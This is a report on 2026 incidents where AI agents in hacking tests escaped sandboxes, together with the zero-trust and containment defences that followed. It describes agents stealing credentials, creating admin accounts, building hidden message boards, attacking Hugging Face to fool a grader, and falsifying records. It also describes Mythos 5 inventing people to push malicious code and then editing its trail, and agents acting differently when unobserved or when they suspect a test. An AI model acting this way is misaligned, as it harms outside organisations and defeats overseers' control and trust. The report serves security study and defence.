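The agents then gained administrator access to a research cluster that supported OpenAI's virtual machines. They read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. They also created public entry points that may have exposed a small part of the internal network to internet traffic.

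The monitoring tool raised an alert at 12:03 UTC, but responders didn't begin stopping the ExploitGym runs until 17:37. In those five and a half hours, the agents read the secrets, took control of the cluster and created another administrator account. At 17:34, an agent also solved the hacking task that OpenAI had assigned it.

The alerts on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July all came at weekends, as did the worst of the attack on Hugging Face. That may be a coincidence, but agents work at full speed through a weekend, when fewer people are usually on duty. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

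In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts models had created, disabled 311 repositories agents had used for messages, and shut down six programs agents had started on the cluster. Withdrawing the credentials OpenAI had issued would have left all of these in place.

OpenAI blocked ExploitGym, initially cut off all outbound network access from the sandboxes, and removed the package server from their environment. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that the pause covered only some aspects of training. OpenAI has since begun redesigning its research network and introduced new rules for handling alerts.

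There is less outside evidence for this part of the case. OpenAI and Greenblatt's team had agreed to cover only 26 June to 13 July, so the account of events in May and on 19 July comes from OpenAI. CrowdStrike, a security company OpenAI had hired, helped validate the key findings.

### Why did the agents do it?

OpenAI's explanation starts with training that rewarded cheating. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It got into the place where OpenAI kept the original, copied it, and received a high score. Training then reinforced this behaviour, so the model was learning that probing its surroundings led to high scores.

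OpenAI reviewed the reasoning from one of the training runs behind the research model and found that both this kind of probing and the more serious forms of unauthorised communication, such as sharing data, had increased as training went on. OpenAI thinks the communication began as a side effect of training models to work together through an approved tool.

The research model was also trained while the first message board and the route to the internet were open. A model that gets a better score by using such gaps may become more inclined to look for others, a risk that employers don't have with people. A gap in a training network can therefore affect how the model behaves long after somebody has closed it. OpenAI's evidence for this is a trend within training, which fits the explanation but doesn't prove it. A stronger test would compare the model with one trained without rewards for using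 such gaps.

The other main cause was persistence on tasks that had no solution. Before the incident, none of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The more reasoning an agent did, the more likely it was to end up on the board. This suggests that removing broken tasks, or giving agents an acceptable way to report them and stop, would be an easy precaution.

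ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of its tasks are impossible to solve as intended, Greenblatt reported. Yet OpenAI's models had solved all but 22% at least once, probably because OpenAI's grader checked only whether an agent had the right flag and not how the agent got it. Models could therefore pass some of the impossible tasks by other means.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flags. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that a second check would reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI had not implemented that check, so the agents could have submitted their flags and passed. Their mistake led to the attack on Hugging Face, which could not have improved their scores.

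Published accounts differ on what the agents were trying to get from Hugging Face. In its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) described an attempt to obtain the test's solutions. Greenblatt concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked so that they could deceive it. Greenblatt's explanation seems better, since most agents already had their flags, and OpenAI acknowledged in its August post that many continued the attack for days afterwards because of what they believed about the grader.

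The investigators' findings are somewhat uncertain. They had six days on site to examine about 1,300 very long transcripts, and they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to read them. They found that Sol made errors and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

If Greenblatt is right about the motive, the target would have been very hard to predict. Security teams often decide what to protect by asking what an insider would gain from taking it. On his account, the agents attacked Hugging Face because of a false belief about a grader, even though it had nothing that could raise their scores. Restricting where agents can go doesn't require guessing what they will want.

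### Which defences failed and which were missing?

Some of OpenAI's defences inside its research network worked. The network controls blocked a direct connection to the internet, and the monitoring tools raised alerts before and during the worst events. The main failures were in the package server, which connected systems that were supposed to be separate, and in how people passed on and acted on the warnings.

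Anyone who defends a company against human insiders would recognize most of these weaknesses: a shared credential, a service with more access than its users, and secrets left where anyone can read them. OpenAI concluded that least privilege, segmentation and strong authentication "remain as vital as ever". The case supports that, but it also shows the limits of fixing weaknesses one at a time. Agents found several previously unknown flaws in the package server, and soon after OpenAI repaired it, they re-established both the message board and internet access.

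None of the protections that OpenAI puts around its products were in place. After the incident, OpenAI reran ExploitGym with the instructions and harness from its production version of ChatGPT. With these, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI also tested a reviewer model that checks risky actions before an agent carries them out, and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested.

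These results are encouraging, although OpenAI calls some of them preliminary. They also make the incident weak evidence about agents that help employees with everyday work under such protections, but much better evidence about training and capability testing, where the protections are often absent. Even there, a hundredfold reduction might not be enough when a developer launches tens of thousands of agents, because a single agent's note started each message board.

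OpenAI also had monitors that read models' reasoning, but they didn't cover these tests. The company calculated that the current version of these monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. That calculation benefits from hindsight, because OpenAI had improved the monitors' ability to recognise the behaviour seen in the incident. An alert would also have helped only if somebody had stopped the run, and on 27 June responders let the agents continue after receiving an alert and correctly identifying what they were doing.

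A model trying to avoid human attention would probably have been harder to catch. The agents did try to falsify records of their work, but OpenAI found that they were nearly always trying to fool the automated grader, not people. They wrote openly about their plans, left tens of thousands of messages on a company server and used it so heavily that it crashed. OpenAI still took more than two months after the first message to shut the activity down.

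## What have other developers and testers recorded?

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July 2026 prompted Anthropic to search its own records for similar cases, and *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the results. Anthropic began the search on 23 July and stopped all its hacking tests the same day. Within a day it had found three incidents in which a Claude model broke into an outside organisation's real systems. They involved six of the 141,006 test runs it reviewed. Anthropic found a fourth incident in August, and other developers and testers have also reported cases. The cases differ in how much of the fault lies with the test environment, the instructions or the model's conduct.

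### Tests connected to the internet

All four of Anthropic's incidents happened in hacking tests built by an outside partner, Irregular. Anthropic believed the test machines had no internet access and told the models so, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left them connected. OpenAI's agents had to find a way out through the package server, whereas Claude already had internet access. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* carries a correction on this point.

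The test machines were also separate from Anthropic's sensitive internal systems, so the incidents don't show what Claude would do on the company's research network. Anthropic's check of its own sandboxes is more relevant to that question. The company ran automated monitors over transcripts of recent internal tests and found no model that had broken out of a sandbox to reach outside resources. It did find various configuration mistakes that models had used. None led to a compromise beyond the sandbox, but similar mistakes next to a heavily shared service could have worse results.

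The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had deliberately connected its test to the internet. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that agents needed to download tools and that a capable human attacker would also have internet access. No agent tried to break out of its virtual machine or attack AISI's own systems. AISI had judged open access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and admits that it didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

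Meta disclosed on 5 August that its Muse Spark 1.1 model had reached the public internet during a hacking test and compromised a real target. In a letter two days later, Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) questioned Meta's sandboxing, its ability to detect such behaviour in real time, and how it authorises tests with reduced safeguards. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) also cites a Google model that gained access to three outside systems.

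Most of these break-ins went unnoticed for some time. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had detected the activity. The fourth incident happened in January, seven months before Anthropic found it. AISI's security team noticed data leaving through an anonymity network on 28 July, three days after the agents' unsanctioned actions began, and staff stopped every run within an hour. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. It then searched about 40,000 older transcripts for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

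The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* treats Anthropic's four incidents as a problem in the supply chain for evaluations rather than as four independent model failures. That is a fair account of how the models reached the internet, but it doesn't explain what they did there or why they responded so differently to signs that their targets were real.

### What the models had been told

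Anthropic told the models in its prompts that there was no internet access but set no limits on where they could look for the flag. A model that came across a real website therefore had some reason to think the site was part of the exercise. One fictional target shared its name with a real company. When four runs of Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the fictional company, they attacked the real one, took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data.

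An internal research model that couldn't reach its assigned target scanned roughly 9,000 others and broke into one. Anthropic reported that in the January incident, an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it couldn't abort its task.

Tasks that were or seemed impossible had also contributed to the OpenAI case. In some of AISI's runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the challenge without going beyond its permitted targets. But agents also went beyond those targets in runs where they had the instructions they needed to solve the task properly. AISI hadn't told the agents to avoid contacting real people, because it hadn't been clear that models with alignment training needed that instruction.

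Anthropic now asks its testing partners to confirm that each challenge is solvable and to state what is in scope. It also wants boundaries written as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as claims about the environment ("You do not have internet access"). These changes are easy to make and probably worthwhile.

However, Mythos 5 didn't follow such instructions for long. Anthropic restarted the model near points where it had taken harmful actions and added a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped at once in 90% of reruns when the reminder was the last thing it read, but in only 40% when the reminder came three steps earlier. An agent session can run for hundreds of steps, so a rule given at the start may have little influence by the end.

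### How the models behaved

In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures. Its later experiments suggested that the models, especially Mythos 5, bore more of the responsibility. Researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the outputs it had received during its incident, one at a time and without context. The copies judged 79% of them to be evidence of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled the evidence as real after only about 1% of its actions. It could therefore recognise the signs, but mostly failed to do so once it had committed to a plan.

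Mythos 5 also admitted possible harm more often when the researchers told it that its operators wouldn't read the answer, in 27% of cases compared with 13%. Anthropic doesn't consider this a large effect, but it is a reason to be cautious about what an agent tells its supervisors.

The UK AISI ran seven models through two practice networks and found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of the 122 runs. Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 and GPT-5.6 Sol for two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs were affected. In the most serious run, the model tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. When somebody challenged the code in public, the model edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the change,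 and AISI found no resulting harm.

Anthropic had reported that its models didn't conceal their actions or work with other agents, but in AISI's test, Mythos 5 tried to mislead a person. One agent also left public messages offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. As in the OpenAI case, separate sandboxes didn't isolate the runs once agents could write to a place that others could read.

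Järviniemi and colleagues then examined whether Mythos 5 would have stopped if it had known more about the maintainer it was attacking. When an agent's record becomes too long, the model continues from a summary of its earlier work. The researchers edited the summary from just before the model submitted the malicious code, adding as many as 16 statements or clues that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They simulated everything that followed. The more they added, the more often the model said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. With all 16, it still continued the attack in every run. When the summary also contained an explicit instruction not to attack, it continued the attack in 3 of 25 runs.

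Six of the seven models in this experiment frequently attacked in circumstances where, if asked, they said the attack would harm real people. When the question was only whether the maintainer was real, the mismatch between the models' answers and actions was clear in just three models, all of them Claude. Either way, a developer can't treat an agent's correct answer about a rule as proof that the agent will follow it.

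Anthropic's own results are a little more encouraging. In its reruns, a single unambiguous line stating that a host was live on the public internet stopped Mythos 5, although in 22% of these reruns the model looked for a simulated way to publish its malicious software. The position of the information may explain the difference. Anthropic put its line in the output the model had just received, while AISI's clues were part of a long summary. This explanation would fit the results with the scope reminder, but neither organisation tested it directly.

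Anthropic has also tested a model before and after training, a comparison missing from OpenAI's account of how training contributed to its incident. Anthropic trained the model on 80 of its real training environments in which models had cheated or could have. In simulations afterwards, the model broke out of its sandbox, attacked internal and outside systems, and tampered with its own scoring. Before this training, the model misbehaved less. Rewarded cheating can therefore produce conduct like that in the OpenAI case, at least in a simulation. Flawed environments are also common. In the spring, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of its production training environments for problems such as cheating, broken tasks and misconfiguration.

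Some milder cases arose when no test had asked the model to attack anything. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, reports that Claude used a basic flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, accessed data that required a token or a fee, and got around limits on its web-fetching tool. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considered these cases much less severe than the break-ins and said they had minimal impact. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company has nevertheless cut live web access for internal evaluations.

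The limits Claude worked around in October are much like those a developer puts on agents doing everyday work. NDTV reported that in February Anthropic had attributed Opus 4.6's limited misalignment to attempts to complete an objective by any means, and thought prompting could correct this. The Mythos 5 results make prompting look like a less dependable fix.

### How often do models cross a boundary?

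Järviniemi and colleagues put eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises, running each exercise two to five times, to find out how widespread the behaviour was. Each exercise named a permitted target and told the model that earlier attempts had failed. Another model simulated the computer systems and the internet, so the attacks had no real effect. The researchers counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to somebody outside the exercise, and looked at the reasons models gave for not doing so.

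| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
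| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The reasons behind some of the low rates make them less reassuring. GPT-5.5 never attempted a delivery, but mainly because it expected or met practical difficulties, so a more capable model with the same tendencies might go further. In 153 of its 200 runs, Opus 4.8 reached the limit on how much text it could process, and it might have attempted more attacks with a higher limit.

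In Anthropic's recreation of its own Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in about 80% of runs, while the later models Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30%. In AISI's test, the rates were 1% for Opus 5 and 0.3% for Mythos 5.1. Mythos 5 was clearly the worst of the three in both tests, but the rates for the other two depend so heavily on the scenario that they can't be used to predict how often an agent would misbehave in daily work.

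Anthropic also gave models tasks that they couldn't complete without probing or breaking their sandbox's boundary, a setup closer to that of a shared cluster. Mythos 5 was again the model most prone to leaving the sandbox.

Monitoring finds misconduct at much lower rates than tests built to provoke it. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's published safety report on Mythos Preview, reports that monitoring found the model circumventing a restriction in less than 0.01% of completions (single replies from the model). One agent session can involve hundreds of completions, so the share of sessions affected could be considerably higher. The figure also includes only the cases that the monitors recognised.

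In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested for deliberate disloyalty by having four models act as coding assistants inside an AI developer. They found no confirmed sabotage of safety research. The setting is the right one for judging insider risk, but the models included Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Opus 4.5, which are well behind those that developers use now.

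### When the model suspects a test

A model's suspicions can distort these rates in either direction. It may attack more freely than it would in reality if it thinks its surroundings are fake, or behave better than usual if it recognises a test of its own conduct.

Järviniemi and colleagues saw signs of both problems. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, so its 32% attack rate is hard to interpret. The 30% that Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 reached in Anthropic's recreation is also hard to interpret, because they took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their environment was simulated. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs while it worked, but identified one 45% of the time when asked afterwards. Later Claude models were much more suspicious, so the researchers couldn't tell how much of the drop from 60% to almost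 nothing came from better conduct and how much from better recognition of tests.

A low rate of misconduct is therefore weak evidence of safety when the model suspects it is being tested. A high rate still deserves attention, even when the model says the scenario is not real. In the actual incidents, Claude models attacked real systems while describing them as simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues report that OpenAI found models reasoning that they were in a simulation in 0.76% of its internal traffic. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat misconduct as important evidence of misalignment whether or not the model believed it was in a simulation.

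## What does zero trust require of a model agent?

An agent that can state a rule may still break it, so a developer needs limits that don't depend on the agent's judgement. Zero trust provides some of these limits by checking each request, wherever on the network it comes from.

### The decision and the checkpoint

NIST's standard description of zero trust, *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), defines it as a set of ideas for making accurate "least privilege per-request access decisions" on a network that the organisation treats as already compromised.

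The description has seven tenets. Rose and colleagues had ordinary organisations in mind, so the examples from a research cluster are only illustrations.

| Tenet | Example on a research cluster |
|---|---|
| Treat every data source and computing service as a resource | The package server needs protection, as well as the model weights |
| Secure all communication, whatever its network location | A request from a sandbox gets the same checks as one from the internet |
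| Grant access per session, with the least privilege the task needs | Permission to read test results doesn't open the training data |
| Decide by a policy that takes account of current conditions | An agent that starts behaving unusually can lose its access |
| Monitor the condition of every asset | A sandbox with a known flaw gets fewer permissions until someone repairs it |
| Check identity and permission before allowing access, and keep rechecking | A long session has to renew its permissions |
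| Collect information about the network and use it to improve security | Refused requests can reveal a policy that is too tight, or an agent that is probing |

Rose and colleagues call these an ideal that an organisation may not fully reach. Few organisations have come close, even for their human staff. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, puts most organisations between the two lowest of the four stages in CISA's Zero Trust Maturity Model.

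A *policy decision point* decides whether to allow each request, and a *policy enforcement point* sits between the requester and the resource, where it can monitor the connection and cut it off. The decision point has two parts. The policy engine applies the organisation's rules to what is known about the requester, then grants, denies or revokes access and logs the decision. The policy administrator carries out the decision by creating a credential for the session and instructing the enforcement point to open or close the connection.

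Rose and colleagues compare the older approach to an airport, where passengers go through one security checkpoint and then mix freely in a boarding area where everyone is trusted. The checkpoint has no effect on what happens beyond it, so the trusted area should be as small as possible. If a single login opened every service on a research cluster, the whole cluster would be one boarding area, whereas zero trust would put a checkpoint at each service.

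A check at the start of a session may be enough for a person who opens one file, but an agent can issue hundreds of commands in a session. Anthropic's *Zero Trust for AI agents* (2026) adapts these ideas into a framework for companies deploying agents. According to *Understanding Anthropic's Zero Trust for AI Agents Guide* (2026), a summary by Pomerium, which sells access-control software, the framework's strictest level calls for a new decision on every action.

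### An identity for each agent

A policy engine can't apply different rules to an agent and an employee if both use the same login. The quickest way to set up an agent is to let it log in as the employee who started it. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post by two of the agency's identity specialists, describes this as common. With a shared login, the agent's actions appear in the logs as the employee's. NIST wants each agent to have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the person or system that operates it.

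OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) divides an agent's identity into several parts, including a record of the software behind it, the identity of the running workload and the task. These let an investigator trace an action to one session and to the person who requested the work. If the software record includes the model version, a developer that suspects a model is misaligned could also find and cut off every session running on it.

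Anthropic gives some agents their own identity and lets others use an employee's. Clinton (2026), its deputy security chief, describes both arrangements in *Zero risk isn't the job*. An agent with one fixed job, such as reviewing code, has its own account with only the access that job needs. A personal agent on an employee's laptop uses the employee's credentials, and the employee is responsible for the result. Clinton warns about the cases in between, where an agent uses a person's authority in systems that the person isn't watching.

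Making the employee responsible makes it clear whom to ask after an incident, but it doesn't limit what the agent can reach. It also works best when the employee pays attention, which is hard when agents produce more work than employees have time to read.

### Credentials that expire and stay outside the sandbox

A separate identity is of limited use if the agent holds a powerful key that never expires. NIST notes that an ordinary access token works for whoever presents it, and that people often leave tokens and keys unprotected in configuration files and logs. Pomerium reports that Anthropic's framework no longer accepts permanent keys even at its lowest level, because an attacker using AI to read a company's code would soon find them. Under the framework, a company that keeps such keys but changes them regularly still has a known gap.

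OpenAI recommends issuing credentials in two steps. A request for work first creates a task token tied to the agent's workload and the requester. The token can also record what the task permits. The agent's harness then exchanges it for a short-lived credential that covers a specific resource and action. Someone who copied that credential could do little with it elsewhere.

Agents work fast enough to do damage before a credential expires, so where the credential is kept also matters. Clinton's rule is that an agent's environment should never hold a credential worth stealing. In the remote version of Claude Cowork, an Anthropic product for office work, the agent sends requests for connected services through a proxy outside the sandbox, which adds the real credentials. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's argument that credentials can't leak from a sandbox they never enter, whether the cause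 is a user, an attacker or a model finding a "creative" path.

Anthropic applies a similar separation to its internal coding agents. Clinton reports that by July 2026 one internal system was writing more than half of the code the company's staff and agents submitted for review. It ran in temporary virtual machines separated from production keys and accounts, and a person reviewed its changes before they took effect.

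An agent can still misuse a credential it never sees, because the proxy acts on the agent's requests. But the agent can't copy that credential or leave it for a later run, as OpenAI's agents did with a stolen signing key. On a research cluster, the same rule would have to cover the experiments an agent submits, because a powerful credential in one of them would be just as exposed.

### One task, two requests

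Suppose an employee asks an agent why a new model's scores on a mathematics test have fallen, and names the dataset that holds the results. The company's systems create a task that allows the agent to read this dataset for the next two hours. The agent starts in a sandbox with its own identity and no credentials.

When the agent requests the dataset, the enforcement point holds the request while the policy engine checks it. The request passes, so the policy administrator issues a credential that grants read access to only this dataset for 15 minutes. The proxy attaches the credential to the request, and the store returns the results.

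The results mention a second store, which holds saved copies of unfinished models. The agent doesn't need these copies to analyse the scores, but it requests them. Its first credential doesn't work there, and when the proxy requests another, the policy engine denies it.

| Check | Test results | Unfinished models |
|---|---|---|
| Is the agent's identity genuine? | Yes | Yes |
| Does the employee have access? | Yes | Yes |
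| Is the task still open? | Yes | Yes |
| Does the task include this resource? | Yes | No |
| Outcome | Temporary credential, read only | Refusal, with a log entry |

Approval for the first store does not give the agent access to the second, as NIST's third tenet requires. If the agent had used the employee's login, it would have obtained the models, because the employee has access to both stores.

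Sometimes the agent will have a good reason to ask for more access. When a legitimate task outgrows its original scope, OpenAI advises companies to pause it and request a decision instead of silently widening the agent's access. The employee might then approve a second temporary credential.

This safeguard depends on people paying attention to each request. Anthropic found that users of its products approved about 93% of permission prompts, and that they paid less attention to each prompt as the number grew. Most of those requests may well have been harmless, so the figure doesn't show how many bad ones got through. For something as sensitive as unfinished models, it would be safer for the person responsible for the store to decide, rather than an employee waiting for an answer.

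### Services that check their callers

The second store in the example must also refuse requests that bypass the policy engine. If it accepted every request from the internal network, the agent could contact it directly. One common solution is mutual TLS, in which two services verify each other's certificates before they exchange data. The store can then accept connections only from the proxy, and the proxy can confirm that it has reached the real store.

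Pomerium reports that Anthropic's framework uses this kind of check as the main way to isolate agents, with network boundaries as a backup. An attacker who gets past a boundary can move on to the services behind it if they accept any caller.

Anthropic has made this change to its own systems. In early April 2026 it began a company-wide security effort, partly because its use of autonomous agents had outgrown traditional access controls and monitoring. Anthropic reported in August that the work included requiring internal services to verify each other's identity before communicating. The company also retired shared internal services and reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems containing model weights or customer data. Standing access is permission that stays active even when no one needs it.

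Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and set strict criteria for each team to meet before returning to its earlier projects. Most teams had met the criteria by early summer. This is good evidence that at least one developer applies zero-trust ideas to its own infrastructure, but the announcement covers each change in a single line. It doesn't give the number of accounts that kept standing access or explain how the company decides what an individual agent may do.

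Even a complete set of checks can fail if an agent gains control of them. Rose and colleagues list subversion of the decision process among the threats to zero trust. An agent with administrator rights over the policy engine could approve its own requests, and every service would accept those approvals. The policy engine therefore needs at least as much protection as the most sensitive resource it controls access to.

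### Whose agents does the guidance cover?

Most of the published guidance is for organisations that buy or deploy agents. OpenAI's guide, written for security chiefs at those organisations, came out in August 2026, the same month as the company's report on the Hugging Face incident. The guide advises against the kind of shared credential that OpenAI's own agents had used. None of this guidance sets out how a developer should run its own research cluster, although much of it would apply there.

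Anthropic's framework sorts controls into three levels. In Pomerium's summary, the lowest requires cryptographic identities, short-lived tokens and rules that deny anything not explicitly allowed. The middle level adds mutual TLS and permissions that increase for a task and then return to normal. The highest adds identities based on secure hardware and access that expires as soon as the work is done. This level is meant for places where a breach would have severe consequences, which surely include a cluster holding the weights of a frontier model. Anthropic doesn't say in its August account of its security work which level its clusters meet.

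*Zero Trust, Zero Citations* criticizes the framework for naming no authors, citing no sources and doubling as an advertisement for Claude Code, but considers its security content competent. The review praises the framework's advice to ask whether a control makes an attack impossible or just tedious. This test is especially relevant to agents, because a tedious obstacle may discourage a dishonest employee but is unlikely to stop models as persistent as those in Anthropic's incidents.

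The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* mainly asks developers to make models safer and leaves sandboxes and access control to the organisations that deploy agents. A developer that runs its own agents has to do both. The Forum recommends fixed limits outside the agent's reasoning, which no text the agent reads can override. It regards two problems as unsolved: how to grant permissions only while a task needs them without making agents much less useful, and how to adapt identity systems designed for predictable software.

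NIST has not yet produced detailed guidance. Its draft *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, February 2026) proposes a project on agents that organisations use internally, including agents that write and deploy software. Much of it consists of questions, such as how to set least privilege for an agent whose necessary actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed". It also lists existing standards that could help. One, SPIFFE, issues cryptographic identities to workloads and would suit the jobs on a research cluster.

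The draft received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, has since published a summary of them. It accepts further comments on a rolling basis through its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. The page now uses "SI", for "super intelligence", in place of "AI". The centre plans to finish with a practice guide based on systems built in its laboratories.

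Much of this work is mainly about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads. Controls outside the agent should also work when it misbehaves without an attacker, and OpenAI's guide says they should hold for misaligned agents. But a company that focuses on attackers may underestimate the risk from its own models. Clinton starts a review of a new agent by asking what untrusted content it will read, and puts the agent-specific risk near zero if the answer is none. OpenAI's agents began misusing the package server because of broken tasks, without any malicious text from outside. Clinton also asks how much damage a misaligned agent could do, and on a research cluster that would be a better first question.

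### Permitted access, harmful use

Suppose the agent in the example reads only the test results and then deliberately gives the employee a false explanation for the fall in scores. The agent passes every access check, because it needed that data and had permission to read it. Anthropic acknowledges, when introducing its framework, that traditional access controls won't stop agents from misusing legitimate permissions. Valenzuela's *The Agent Identity Problem* makes a similar point about hijacked agents, which can have a valid identity, a trusted device and a normal network address, none of which reveals what the agent is trying to do.

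OpenAI's guide tries to narrow this gap by tying permission to the purpose of a task. In its example, an agent that processes invoices notices that a subscription it uses is about to lapse and tries to renew it so the work can continue. The supplier and the amount may be within its limits, but nobody has authorised it to sign a contract. A company can prevent this by letting the agent pay approved invoices but requiring a separate decision for any new commitment.

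Such a line is much harder to draw around open-ended research work, such as Claude's repair of the crashing training jobs. A developer could give an agent doing such work broad access from the start, but then the checks would block very little. If the access were narrow, the agent would often ask for more, and people might approve its requests without much thought.

Resilient Cyber describes a partial solution called *least agency*, which limits an agent's freedom to choose its actions as well as the resources it can reach. For example, a company can give an agent a form that runs only a few kinds of database query, instead of unrestricted access to the database. On a research cluster, a repair agent could have a tool that restarts a job with one setting changed, instead of a full command line. This seems practical for routine repairs, but it offers less protection when the agent writes new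 training code, because that code can do anything the training job is permitted to do.

Agents can also get around their individual limits by asking one another for help. Clinton describes an Anthropic agent that could read production logs, post in Slack and draft documents during an emergency. In November 2025 the company moved it from Claude Opus 4 to Opus 4.5 and changed nothing else. During an incident soon afterwards, the agent found the cause before any person arrived. It then messaged another agent, which had access to the code, and asked it to write a fix.

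A person reviewed the fix before it went into use, and neither agent exceeded its permissions. Clinton considers this proof that the controls worked, since the worst likely result was a line from the logs appearing in a proposed code change. That is fair for this case, but anyone who had looked only at the first agent's permissions would have concluded that it could not get code changed. So a developer has to consider what its agents can do together, and check again whenever it gives them a more capable model.

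## How can a research network contain a compromised workload?

A developer can check every request for access and still lose control of a workload. An agent may take over the machine it runs on, or find an unknown flaw in a service it has permission to use. Containment puts barriers around each workload to keep a compromise from spreading to the rest of the network.

OpenAI now designs its research network on the assumption that any individual workload, service or machine may be compromised, including through flaws nobody has found yet, according to its August 2026 report on the Hugging Face breach.

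### Five boundaries

A workload on a research cluster can have five boundaries around it, listed here from the inside out.

| Boundary | What it separates | What can undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Container | Programs on the same machine from one another | A flaw in the kernel they share |
| Virtual machine | The sandbox from the physical machine | A flaw in the software that imitates a computer |
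| Cluster network rules | Workloads from one another and from services they don't need | A service that many workloads use |
| Company boundary | The research cluster from offices, products and customer data | A login or network link that works on both sides |
| Internet boundary | The company's machines from everyone else's | An approved destination that passes traffic on |

Containers on the same machine share its kernel, the core of the operating system, which manages memory, files and network connections for every program. The kernel handles several hundred kinds of request, and a serious flaw in the code for any of them can expose the whole machine, including the other containers.

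A virtual machine has its own kernel. A program that took control of that kernel would still be inside the virtual machine, and could reach the physical machine only through a flaw in the software that runs the virtual machine or in its virtual devices, such as a network card. That leaves much less to attack. When two of OpenAI's agents took control of their virtual machines in July, that alone did not give them control of the physical machines underneath.

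Some products fall between the two. Willison reports that Anthropic's Claude.ai uses gVisor, a program that handles most of a container's requests itself so fewer reach the real kernel.

The two kinds of sandbox can also be combined. CrowdStrike's *Secure Agent Harness Execution* describes how the security company contains the agents it uses for hacking research. Each harness runs in its own virtual machine, and the agent's code runs in containers inside that machine. The containers isolate untested code from the harness, and the virtual machine isolates both from the physical machine. Staff can inspect the virtual machine after a run or restore it to a clean state. Geiger's *Why your AI agent needs two sandboxes* (2026) makes a similar case for combining two products from NVIDIA and Red Hat.

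The outer three boundaries control network traffic. Inside the cluster, the rules might let an agent session connect to a package server but not to another session. Further out, the company can isolate whole environments. CrowdStrike runs its riskier agents in separate cloud accounts with their own identities, logs and access rules, so a login stolen from one account should not work in another.

Default-deny egress blocks all outgoing internet traffic except to destinations the company has listed as allowed. Its main advantage over a list of forbidden destinations is that mistakes are easier to notice. If an engineer leaves a necessary site off the allowed list, a job fails and its owner complains, whereas forgetting to forbid a dangerous site breaks nothing and probably goes unnoticed.

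### Routes through other services

Suppose a cluster has three network rules. A sandbox can't connect to the internet, but it can connect to the package server. The package server can connect to the internet because it has to fetch new packages.

It is sensible to let a sandbox reach a package server, and to let that server reach the internet, but together these rules may give the sandbox a route to the internet. The route is closed if the server only hands out packages it already holds. If the server fetches any address a caller gives it, the sandbox effectively has its own internet connection. A firewall at the internet boundary may not block this traffic, because it comes from the server, which is allowed to send it.

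OpenAI calls such routes "transitive" and notes that they can also run through cloud infrastructure and private network links. They can also connect workloads to one another. Even if a company blocked direct traffic between all 499,500 pairs in a group of 1,000 sandboxes, a single server where every sandbox can write and read files would still connect them.

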